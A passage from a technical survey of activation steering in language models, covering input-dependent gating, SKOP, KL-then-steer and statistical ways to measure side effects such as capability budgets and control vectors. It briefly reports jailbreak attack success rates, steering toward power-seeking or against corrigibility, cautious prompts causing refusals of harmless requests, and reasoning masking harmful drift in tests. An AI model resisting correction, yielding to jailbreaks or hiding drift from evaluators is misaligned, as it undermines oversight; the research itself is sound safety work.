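A gate that is either open or closed treats a borderline prompt like an obvious one. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead scale the intervention separately for every token. At each steered layer, they train a classifier on 32 examples of the unwanted behavior and 32 neutral ones. In use, the classifier gives each token's activation a score g between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

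h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h),

where T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. If steering would add 10 units along a direction, a token with a score of 0.9 gets 9 units and a token with a score of 0.05 gets half a unit.

One demonstration steered a model away from the subject of bananas and tested it on an unrelated story about an old man in a forest. With two fixed methods, the model abandoned the story and began writing about computer code. With scaled versions of the same methods, it continued the story, even though their maximum strength was twice as high.

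Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared fixed and scaled steering by reducing toxicity in three models. They chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table gives the percentage of toxic output under fixed steering, then under scaled steering. LinEAS trains the interventions at all layers together.

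| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, fixed / scaled | 13.7 / 8.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 14.2 / 9.8 |
| ITI, fixed / scaled | 16.5 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 18.8 / 13.8 |
| LinEAS, fixed / scaled | 9.8 / 4.0 | 6.5 / 2.3 | 15.6 / 12.8 |
| Conditional steering | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Scaling the strength to each input reduced toxicity further in all nine comparisons, by between 18% and 65%, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the fixed version. This is good evidence that a uniform strength achieves less of the intended change than a developer could get for similar damage to the model's capabilities. But depending on the input is not enough to make a method better. On Gemma, fixed CAA left less toxicity than either conditional steering or AlphaSteer.

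AlphaSteer computes a separate steering vector for each activation by multiplying the activation by a matrix. Like AlphaEdit, it confines the change to directions in which a sample of harmless inputs has almost no activation, so the vector should be close to zero for harmless prompts. When Canesse and colleagues tested it for refusal, it led to more refusals of harmful prompts than conditional steering on all four models, and to more answers to similar harmless prompts. But it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 to 10.3 points, more than conditional steering did on every model. This may be because the harmless sample didn't cover the directions that are active for MMLU's exam questions.

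Scaled steering also depends on its classifier. If the classifier cannot separate the two groups, its scores stay near 0.5 and every token gets about half the full intervention, which is nearly the same as applying a weaker fixed steering.

### A different direction for each input

IDEEA varies the direction instead of the strength. Wang and colleagues apply it in selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens. In each head, they group the activations for truthful answers into two to six clusters, and do the same for untruthful answers. They then pair the clusters so that the directions from untruthful to truthful are as similar as possible. One version of the method, min-perp, uses the direction most closely aligned with each new activation.

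ITI, the matching fixed method, selects heads in the same way but uses one average direction in each. Across six models, min-perp raised the combined TruthfulQA score for truth and informativeness by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered models, compared with 16.2% for ITI. But ITI scored slightly higher than min-perp on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. SEA, which applies the same pair of projections to every input, also scored higher than min-perp on Llama 2 7B (0.873 to 0.785) and Qwen2.5 7B.

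Wang and colleagues suggest that a single direction pushes models toward uninformative answers such as "I have no comment". On Llama 2 7B, ITI raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp lowered it to 15%. Outright refusals cannot account for ITI's increase, because they fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. CAA, which is also fixed, lowered the share of uninformative answers to 17%, so using the same direction for every input does not by itself explain ITI's increase on this model.

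### A gate on each dimension

Even when a method steers the right token, it usually changes every dimension of the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two filters to select which dimensions to change. The first, computed once, selects only dimensions whose values reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behavior. The second runs at every token and keeps a selected dimension only if its current value is more typical of the examples with that behavior.

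Suppose the steering vector is (2, 2, 2). The first dimension carries no information about toxicity, the second has a value typical of toxic text, and the third already has a value typical of harmless text. GAPS adds (0, 2, 0) instead of the whole vector.

Fereidouni and colleagues added these filters to conditional steering and to scaled steering, and allowed about the same loss of fluency and knowledge as in the toxicity table above. On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. Scaled steering lowered this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48%. The filters also made steering more effective in the other seven combinations of model, task and steering method. A method that already chooses when to steer can therefore still be improved by altering what the steering changes.

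Some of the improvement came from the first filter, which is the same for every token and so adds no further dependence on the input. On its own, it lowered toxicity on Gemma from 3.52% to 2.06%, but it was less reliable on other tasks and made the result worse in two of the eight combinations. The second filter alone lowered toxicity on Gemma to 1.26%, but it assumes that wanted and unwanted behavior are equally likely. If only 10 requests in 1,000 need steering, as in the earlier example, this assumption makes the filter steer too often. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed probability when most inputs are harmless, but they did not test this.

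### Protecting attention with a fixed vector

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found a fixed vector that avoids much of the damage, which suggests that uniformity is not the main problem. They studied steering of queries, the vectors a model uses to decide which tokens to attend to. An attention head compares the current token's query with a vector for each token in the context, called its key (not the same as a key in model editing), and draws most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best.

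Adding λr to a query changes the difference between the scores of tokens a and b by

λ r·(kₐ − k_b) / √d,

where kₐ and k_b are their keys and d is the length of the query. Attention stays the same only if r is at right angles to all such differences. In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention away from them. One steered model said that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

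Removing every part of the vector that changes attention also removed most of its effect on behavior. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, removes only the main directions that separate the keys of important tokens from those of other tokens, and only in the 20% of attention heads where the vector would disturb attention most. The resulting vectors are still the same for every input.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The three target behaviors are power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). SADI builds a steering vector from each input. The capability average covers GSM8K and tests of instruction following, science and common sense.

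| Method | Three behaviors (1 to 4) | TruthfulQA | Capability average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| Original fixed vectors | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| Fixed vectors with SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |
| Conditional steering | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 58.6 |

SKOP kept more than 95% of the original vectors' effectiveness and reduced the average loss of capability from 55% to 7%, although the GSM8K score still fell by 11%. Both versions steer the same queries on every input, so this close comparison is strong evidence that much of the damage came from particular components of the vectors.

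SKOP's advantage over the two input-dependent methods is less clear. It preserved more capability than either, but SADI scored higher on TruthfulQA, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. Both methods also steer different activations from SKOP. A gate may be poorly suited to targets like power-seeking, because steering was meant to produce that behavior in answer to any question, leaving no special class of inputs to detect. SKOP applies only to query steering, so the result may not hold for vectors added to a layer's main activations.

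### Training a model to tolerate a vector

Stickland and colleagues changed the model instead of the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, adds random steering vectors while the model processes ordinary questions. It trains the model to keep its predictions close to those of the original, unsteered model, as measured by KL divergence. The developer then applies the desired vector to every input.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with a vector meant to make the model more cautious. At moderate strength, the vector lowered the original model's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05, while the trained model scored 6.43 with it, so the training prevented about 80% of the loss. At a higher strength, the original model scored 4.67 and the trained model 5.17, so the training prevented only about 27% of the loss. At this higher strength, both models gave in to 74% of attacks in which the attacker writes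 the beginning of a harmful answer, compared with 92% for the original model without steering.

Prompting was a strong baseline in the capability tests but did badly here. Two system prompts that urged caution lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.54 and 4.44, mainly because the model refused harmless requests.

KL-then-steer applies the same vector to every input, but it succeeds only if the vector affects jailbreaks more than ordinary questions. The training could have made the model ignore the vector on all inputs. Stickland and colleagues found that the vector still worked on jailbreaks, which they attribute to jailbreaks being unlike the ordinary questions used in training. In effect, the training partly replaced a gate that decides when to steer. The original model with Llama Guard 2 as a gate performed about as well as the trained model without one.

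### Needless steering and the harm that remains

Conditional steering prevented 83% to 99% of the MMLU loss by not steering most unrelated questions. SKOP prevented about 88% of the average capability loss while still steering every question. Although the experiments used different vectors and tests, the two shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be separate parts of one total. A vector harms performance on an unrelated question only if it is applied to that question and contains something disruptive, so removing either cause prevents most of the loss.

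A gate that decides which inputs to steer can't prevent side effects on inputs that need steering. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a value hidden in a long text. With 16,000 tokens of text, accuracy fell from 97.8% without steering to 72.6% with the original fixed vectors and 88.2% with the improved vectors from SKOP. Every request needed the steering, so none of this loss came from applying it to the wrong inputs.

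The best remedy therefore depends on how many requests need the change. When few do, as with refusing harmful requests, most of the lost general ability comes from steering requests that don't need it, and even an imperfect gate can prevent much of that loss. The gate's mistakes then occur mainly on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When nearly every request needs the change, as with a required format, a gate can exempt few requests from steering, so the developer needs a less disruptive vector.

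## How to measure side effects

Neither a gate nor a less disruptive vector removes every side effect, so a developer still has to measure what remains. A developer who tries many settings can pick one whose benchmark scores held up by chance, so reporting that scores barely fell on a few benchmarks is not enough. In November 2026, Raj tested a stricter procedure on steering vectors, in which the developer decides beforehand how much performance loss to accept, then confirms the chosen setting on new data.

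### A budget for lost capability

The budget is the largest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, that the developer will accept on any of a chosen set of benchmarks. After setting it, the developer follows five steps:

1. Divide the data. Examples of the target behavior go into three groups, for building the vector, choosing its settings and running the final test. Each benchmark's questions go into two groups, for choosing and for the final test.
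2. Choose the layer on behavior alone. Build a vector at every layer and pick the layer where steering changes the target behavior most, adding the best result in each direction. The benchmarks play no part yet.
3. Choose the strength. At that layer, run the benchmarks at several strengths and discard any strength whose lower confidence bound exceeds the budgeted loss on any benchmark. Of the rest, take the one that changes the behavior most. If none qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
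4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength.
5. Test the frozen setting on the data held back. The behavior must still change in the intended direction, and every benchmark must again stay within the budget. If the setting fails, the developer records the failure and does not choose another.

The lower confidence bound is the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the measured change in accuracy is −0.5 points, with an interval from −2 to +1. The setting fails a 1-point budget because the data are compatible with a 2-point loss, although the loss would not be significant in an ordinary significance test. Using fewer questions makes a loss less likely to be significant, but it makes a setting harder to approve under Raj's rule.

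Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which stroke patients have one ward round by telemedicine and one in person. Telemedicine counts as non-inferior only if the data rule out a loss of quality larger than a margin set in advance.

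### How the chosen settings performed

Raj tested the procedure on seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behavior in both directions in each model gave 56 cases. The protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage). Each benchmark had between 1,418 and 1,500 questions for choosing the steering strength and between 1,172 and 1,500 for the final test.

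Steering's intended effect was almost as large on new questions as on the questions used to choose the settings. Across 109 distinct settings, it raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 0.124 on the new questions and 0.125 on the original ones.

The capability results were less stable. With a 1-point budget, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behavior on new data, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 settings (72.7%) passed both tests. A 5-point budget raised the pass rate only slightly, to 43 of 56 (76.8%).

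Some failures are expected because the procedure picks the greatest strength that qualifies. That strength will often have qualified only narrowly, and it can easily fail on a new sample of questions. The final test therefore needs data that wasn't used to choose the strength.

A budget also protects only the abilities it covers. At the settings chosen with a 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, which the budget did not cover, fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%. Both losses tended to grow with the size of the vector relative to the activations, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for the Wikipedia text. A developer who can accept a weaker effect can therefore use a smaller vector and reduce the risk to untested abilities.

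### How many questions a test needs

Raj cautions that the low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect the limited number of questions. A short calculation supports this. When the same questions go to the original and the modified model, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√[(p − d²) / n],

where p is the share of questions on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, d is the net change, and n is the number of questions. Hengelbrock and colleagues give the equivalent formula for patients who receive both treatments.

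Suppose a setting changes whether 10% of answers are correct, with equal gains and losses. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is √(0.10 / 1,500), or 0.82 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.6 points. The lower bound is then −1.6, so the setting fails a 1-point loss limit even though it caused no net loss. With the same number of questions and no net loss, it would pass only if fewer than about 3.9% of the answers changed.

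Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes 0.10 × (1.96 / 0.01)², or about 3,840 questions. With that many questions, a harmless vector still passes only half the time. Measured accuracy varies by chance, so half of harmless vectors will appear to do slight damage, which pushes the lower bound below −1. For an 80% chance of passing, the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses 2.80 instead of 1.96. The table applies this formula to a vector that changes 10% of answers and causes no real loss.

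| Budget | Questions for a 50% chance of passing | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,840 | 7,850 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 |

With 1,500 questions, such a vector has about a 23% chance of meeting a 1-point budget on one benchmark and a 96% chance of meeting a 3-point budget. This could explain much of the jump in Raj's pass rates between the two budgets. Approval is harder if the vector must pass several benchmarks. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing all three. Some benchmarks are also too small for a strict budget. Raj's two sets of ARC-Challenge questions total 2,590, which is too few for a 1-point budget at this rate of change, even if a developer used them all at once.

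The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so if 10% of the answers change and the net change is zero, the 95% interval is ±7.7 points. Arithmetic answers may change more often. If 20% change and the model loses 10 points, the interval runs from −20.7 to +0.7, so even that loss would not be statistically significant. Only 14 of Raj's 56 cases showed a significant fall on GSM8K, but the other 42 do not show that arithmetic was unaffected. The average loss of 10.24 points is more reliable than any single case, but less reliable than an average over 56 independent tests, because every case used the same 64 questions.

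Miller recommends several ways to get more from a test:

- **Compare question by question.** Treating the two models' scores as independent throws away the fact that both find the same questions hard. For two models that each score 65% on 1,500 questions, the interval would be ±3.4 points instead of ±1.6.
- **Count related questions as a group.** MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error for one model, so 2,500 translated questions are worth far fewer than 2,500 separate ones.
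- **Answer each question several times** if the model samples its answers at random. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer to ten on 198 questions reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

It is common for 10% of a model's answers to change with no change in accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which studied models compressed to run more efficiently. Compression, too, is a change that applies to every input. In most of their tests, accuracy moved by no more than 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, which requires longer answers, 12% to 30% switched.

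Gains can balance losses even though a multiple-choice question has one right answer and several wrong ones. A model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more often. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and a change to the model alters 8% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. These rates are close to those Dutta and colleagues measured for one compressed version of Llama 2 7B. The model loses 40 right answers and changes 75 wrong ones. If 40 of those 75 become right, accuracy is still 50%, but 80 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another 35 have changed from one wrong option to another.

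Someone who relied on the 40 lost answers is worse off, regardless of the average. Compressed models with many switches also wrote worse, scoring significantly lower on MT-Bench, the conversation test.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its direction:

new score = old score + V(2f − 1) / N,

where V is the number of answers that switched, f is the share of those that improved, and N is the number of questions. If 100 of 1,000 answers switch and half improve, the score stays the same. If only 30% improve, it falls by 4 points.

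KL divergence can rule out a badly damaging setting, but it cannot rank the benchmark scores of the mild settings that a developer is most likely to choose between. Among 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model, KL divergence had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the average benchmark score, but badly damaged versions produced that correlation. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, its correlation with the score was zero, while its correlation with the number of switched answers was 0.94. A second family of models showed the same pattern less strongly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* also relates KL divergence to the rate of switched answers through a power law.

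Perplexity has a similar weakness, because increases in the probability of some words can cancel out decreases in others when averaged. These results come from compressed models. A steering vector, which shifts every activation in the same direction, may produce less balanced changes. Counting gains and losses separately takes no extra runs, so there is little reason to report only the average.

### Noise in an unchanged model

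Some answers change even when the model stays the same. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that some grades changed after restarting the software that runs a model, and also after sending it the same requests in a different order. Most of these changes were in answers where two tokens were almost equally likely at some point. A developer who attributes every changed answer to the vector will therefore overstate its effect.

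It helps to compare the original model with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two runs of the unchanged model should show no average difference, and the spread between them measures the noise. This is also a good time to compare the exact prompts that the original and changed models receive, since a faulty template spoiled the first run of the stock-forecast study.

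Kaplan also recommends trying the test on changes of known strength to learn how small a change it can detect. Kaplan did this by training two small models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested models, not from the language model that judged their answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better judge.

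Two of Kaplan's findings affect how a developer should test any modified model. First, the harm was concentrated in a few behaviors, such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, so a single score averaged over all the behaviors would have missed it. Second, reasoning before answering could mask the change. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave normal answers even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Nobody has shown that reasoning also masks the effects of steering, but testing with reasoning both on and off would show whether it does.

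### From multiple choice to free text

Raj's budgets and behavior scores all come from choices between fixed options. To test whether the effects also appeared in ordinary writing, Raj gave each model 24 open questions for each of three behaviors, at the settings chosen with a 3-point budget. A language model rated each response from 0 to 4 for the behavior, without being told which responses were steered.

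| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering worked as intended in both directions only for flattery. Steering toward refusal did not increase refusal, and steering against hallucination made it slightly worse. Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, so small differences are weak evidence.

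The open questions also revealed unfinished answers, a failure that multiple choice cannot show. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 did not finish 7 of its 24 answers when steered away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj removed these cases, along with the matching responses from the other conditions, before scoring the rest. The scores in the table therefore leave out some of the worst damage, so a developer should count unfinished answers as a separate side effect.

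Part of the gap between the two formats may come from the answer letters, which Tan and colleagues had already found to influence a vector's effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions with options A, B and C, then reassigned the letters on the test questions. On a set of questions about social norms, the vectors shifted the scores of the original letters more than the scores of the answers those letters had originally stood for.

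Tasks with several steps can reveal side effects that don't show up in the first step. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on the use of software tools in *RealControlBench*. The model had to call a tool, ask for missing information or recognize that no suitable tool was available. On Qwen3-8B, the PCA method made the right first decision 42.0% of the time, slightly more often than prompting (40.5%), but it completed the follow-up only 16.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Another test measured whether a model's reasoning could be shortened without making its answers worse. One vector shortened Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning by 20%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. A prompt shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

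A behavioral change also needs testing on subjects it was not built from. Raj built flattery vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested each on the other subject. The effect had the right sign in 14 of 16 cases, but vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept less than half their effect on the new one. A test of robust specificity, such as the disguised harmful requests that Goyal and Daumé III used, would also cover the behaviors closest to the target.

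Comparing the vectors cannot replace these measurements. When Raj steered each of the seven behaviors and measured the other six, the cosine similarity between two behaviors' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one behavior on the other. The correlation with the size of the effect, regardless of sign, was 0.04. Forecasts from an unsteered model, like those of Ong and colleagues, are best used to decide what to test first.

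### Control vectors

A further question is whether an effect comes from the concept a vector represents or from disturbing the model at all. To find out, researchers apply control vectors, which should not represent the concept, under the same conditions. There are several ways to make a fair comparison:

- **Matched by size.** The control points in a random direction and has the same length as the real vector. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.
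- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher swaps the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs, then builds a vector in the usual way. The control comes from the same texts, but the pairing no longer consistently represents the concept.
- **Matched by KL divergence.** The researcher adjusts the strength of a random vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

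The last kind corrects the flaw in matching vectors by size. If a model is 25 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, a vector in the first direction causes 25 times as much divergence as an equally long vector in the second. The divergence from a small shift grows with the square of its length, so making the second vector five times as long equalizes the divergence.

Raj made 20 controls of each kind for each of the 109 settings. The real vectors raised the probability of the desired answer by 0.124 on average, and the controls had almost no average effect. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls' effects at 96% of settings when the controls were matched by size, 84% when they were matched by KL divergence, and 72% when they used shuffled labels.

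These comparisons are about the target behavior, but the same controls can test side effects. If a KL-matched random vector lowers GSM8K scores as much as the real one, the drop probably comes from disturbing the model. If only the real vector lowers them, the drop is linked to what the vector represents, and a different vector might avoid it.

### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined the controls themselves in *SteerCheck*, a protocol for deciding what a steering experiment has established. It has six steps:

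1. Fix a level of KL divergence on neutral prompts, so that all vectors disturb the model equally.
2. Set the strength of every vector, real or control, from those prompts alone, so that nobody can tune it to improve the result.
3. Record how closely each control points in the direction of the real vector, and plot its effect against that similarity.
4. For shuffled-label controls, report how much of the real vector's direction they retain.
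5. Test separate claims separately: whether the score changes, whether it changes more than with controls, whether reversing the vector reverses the effect, and whether actual answers improve.
6. Before concluding that a vector has no specific effect, plant directions of known strength to check that the test would have detected one.

The protocol was applied to a vector for reducing flattery in Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each kind. One kind of control was a random direction within the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most. The real vector shifted the gap between the logits of the two answers by 4.23.

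| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls stronger than the real vector | Cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat both kinds of random control but narrowly missed the strict threshold that Luo, Liang and Xuan had set for shuffled labels. It missed because shuffling, which is supposed to remove the concept, left a quarter of the shuffled vectors pointing largely the same way as the real one, including all four that beat it (last column).

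For example, suppose three pairs of examples give the differences (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0), which average to (5, 0). Swapping the labels of the third pair changes the average to about (1.7, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction. Rescaling it to the usual strength then turns the control back into the real vector. Adding more pairs does not solve the problem if most of the differences lie along one line. Raj's shuffled controls may have had the same problem, which could be why the real vectors beat them less often. Their average effect would still be near zero, because shuffling is as likely to reverse the direction as to preserve it.

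A vector can beat random controls even when many rather different vectors would have most of the same effect. In the plot from step 3, the real vector did better than a random direction, but vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect.

Another test in *SteerCheck* can directly expose a side effect of a vector against flattery, which should make a model correct users who are wrong without contradicting users who are right. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested both situations with 64 facts, two models and two ways of scoring fixed answers. The vector improved scores when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but lowered scores when the user was right in three of them. It may just have made the models more likely to disagree, whether or not the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have counted as success.

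The scoring method also affected the results here. When three people rated freely written answers, the vector for DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the rate of correct facts by 17 points with mistaken users and did no clear harm with other users, although it had failed both tests with fixed answers. The vector for Qwen, which had passed one of those tests, made almost no difference. An automatic judge could not resolve the discrepancy because its agreement score with the raters was 0.56, below the 0.80 required by the plan.

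*SteerCheck* complements a capability budget but cannot replace one. It addresses why the target behavior changed, while Raj's procedure limits the loss on chosen benchmarks. *SteerCheck*'s detailed results on control vectors also cover only one behavior at one layer of one model.

### What each measure can detect

The first row shows how many questions a developer needs for an 80% chance of confirming that the vector does no real damage, assuming that this is true and that 10% of answers change.

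| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same questions before and after | Net loss of a tested ability | Losses balanced by gains; untested abilities | About 870 questions for a 3-point budget, 7,850 for 1 point |
| Switched answers, with gains and losses separate | Changes that cancel in the average | Changes in tone or manner | Nothing extra if the developer keeps every answer |
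| KL divergence | The size of a shift in predictions | Whether the shift is for the better | Low, but requires both models' probabilities |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Broad damage to language | Shifts that cancel; faulty reasoning | Low |
| A judge's ratings of many behaviors | Changes in manner, such as more flattery | Rare failures; errors the judge shares | High: about 128,000 responses for a full matrix |
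| Free text and tasks with several steps | Unfinished answers; errors that build up | Small losses, when the tasks are few | High: long outputs that are hard to grade |
| The same tests on new kinds of input | Harm that appears only under distribution shift | Shifts that nobody thought to test | One more round of testing for each shift |
| Locality questions after an edit | Damage to other facts | Lost general abilities; gradual drift, if the scoring is lenient | Moderate: needs questions close to the edited fact |
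| Matched control vectors | Whether an effect depends on the chosen direction | Whether the effect is harmful | High: 20 to 320 vectors of each kind |
| The original model compared with itself | Noise from sampling, software and the judge | Faults that affect every run equally | One more run of each test |
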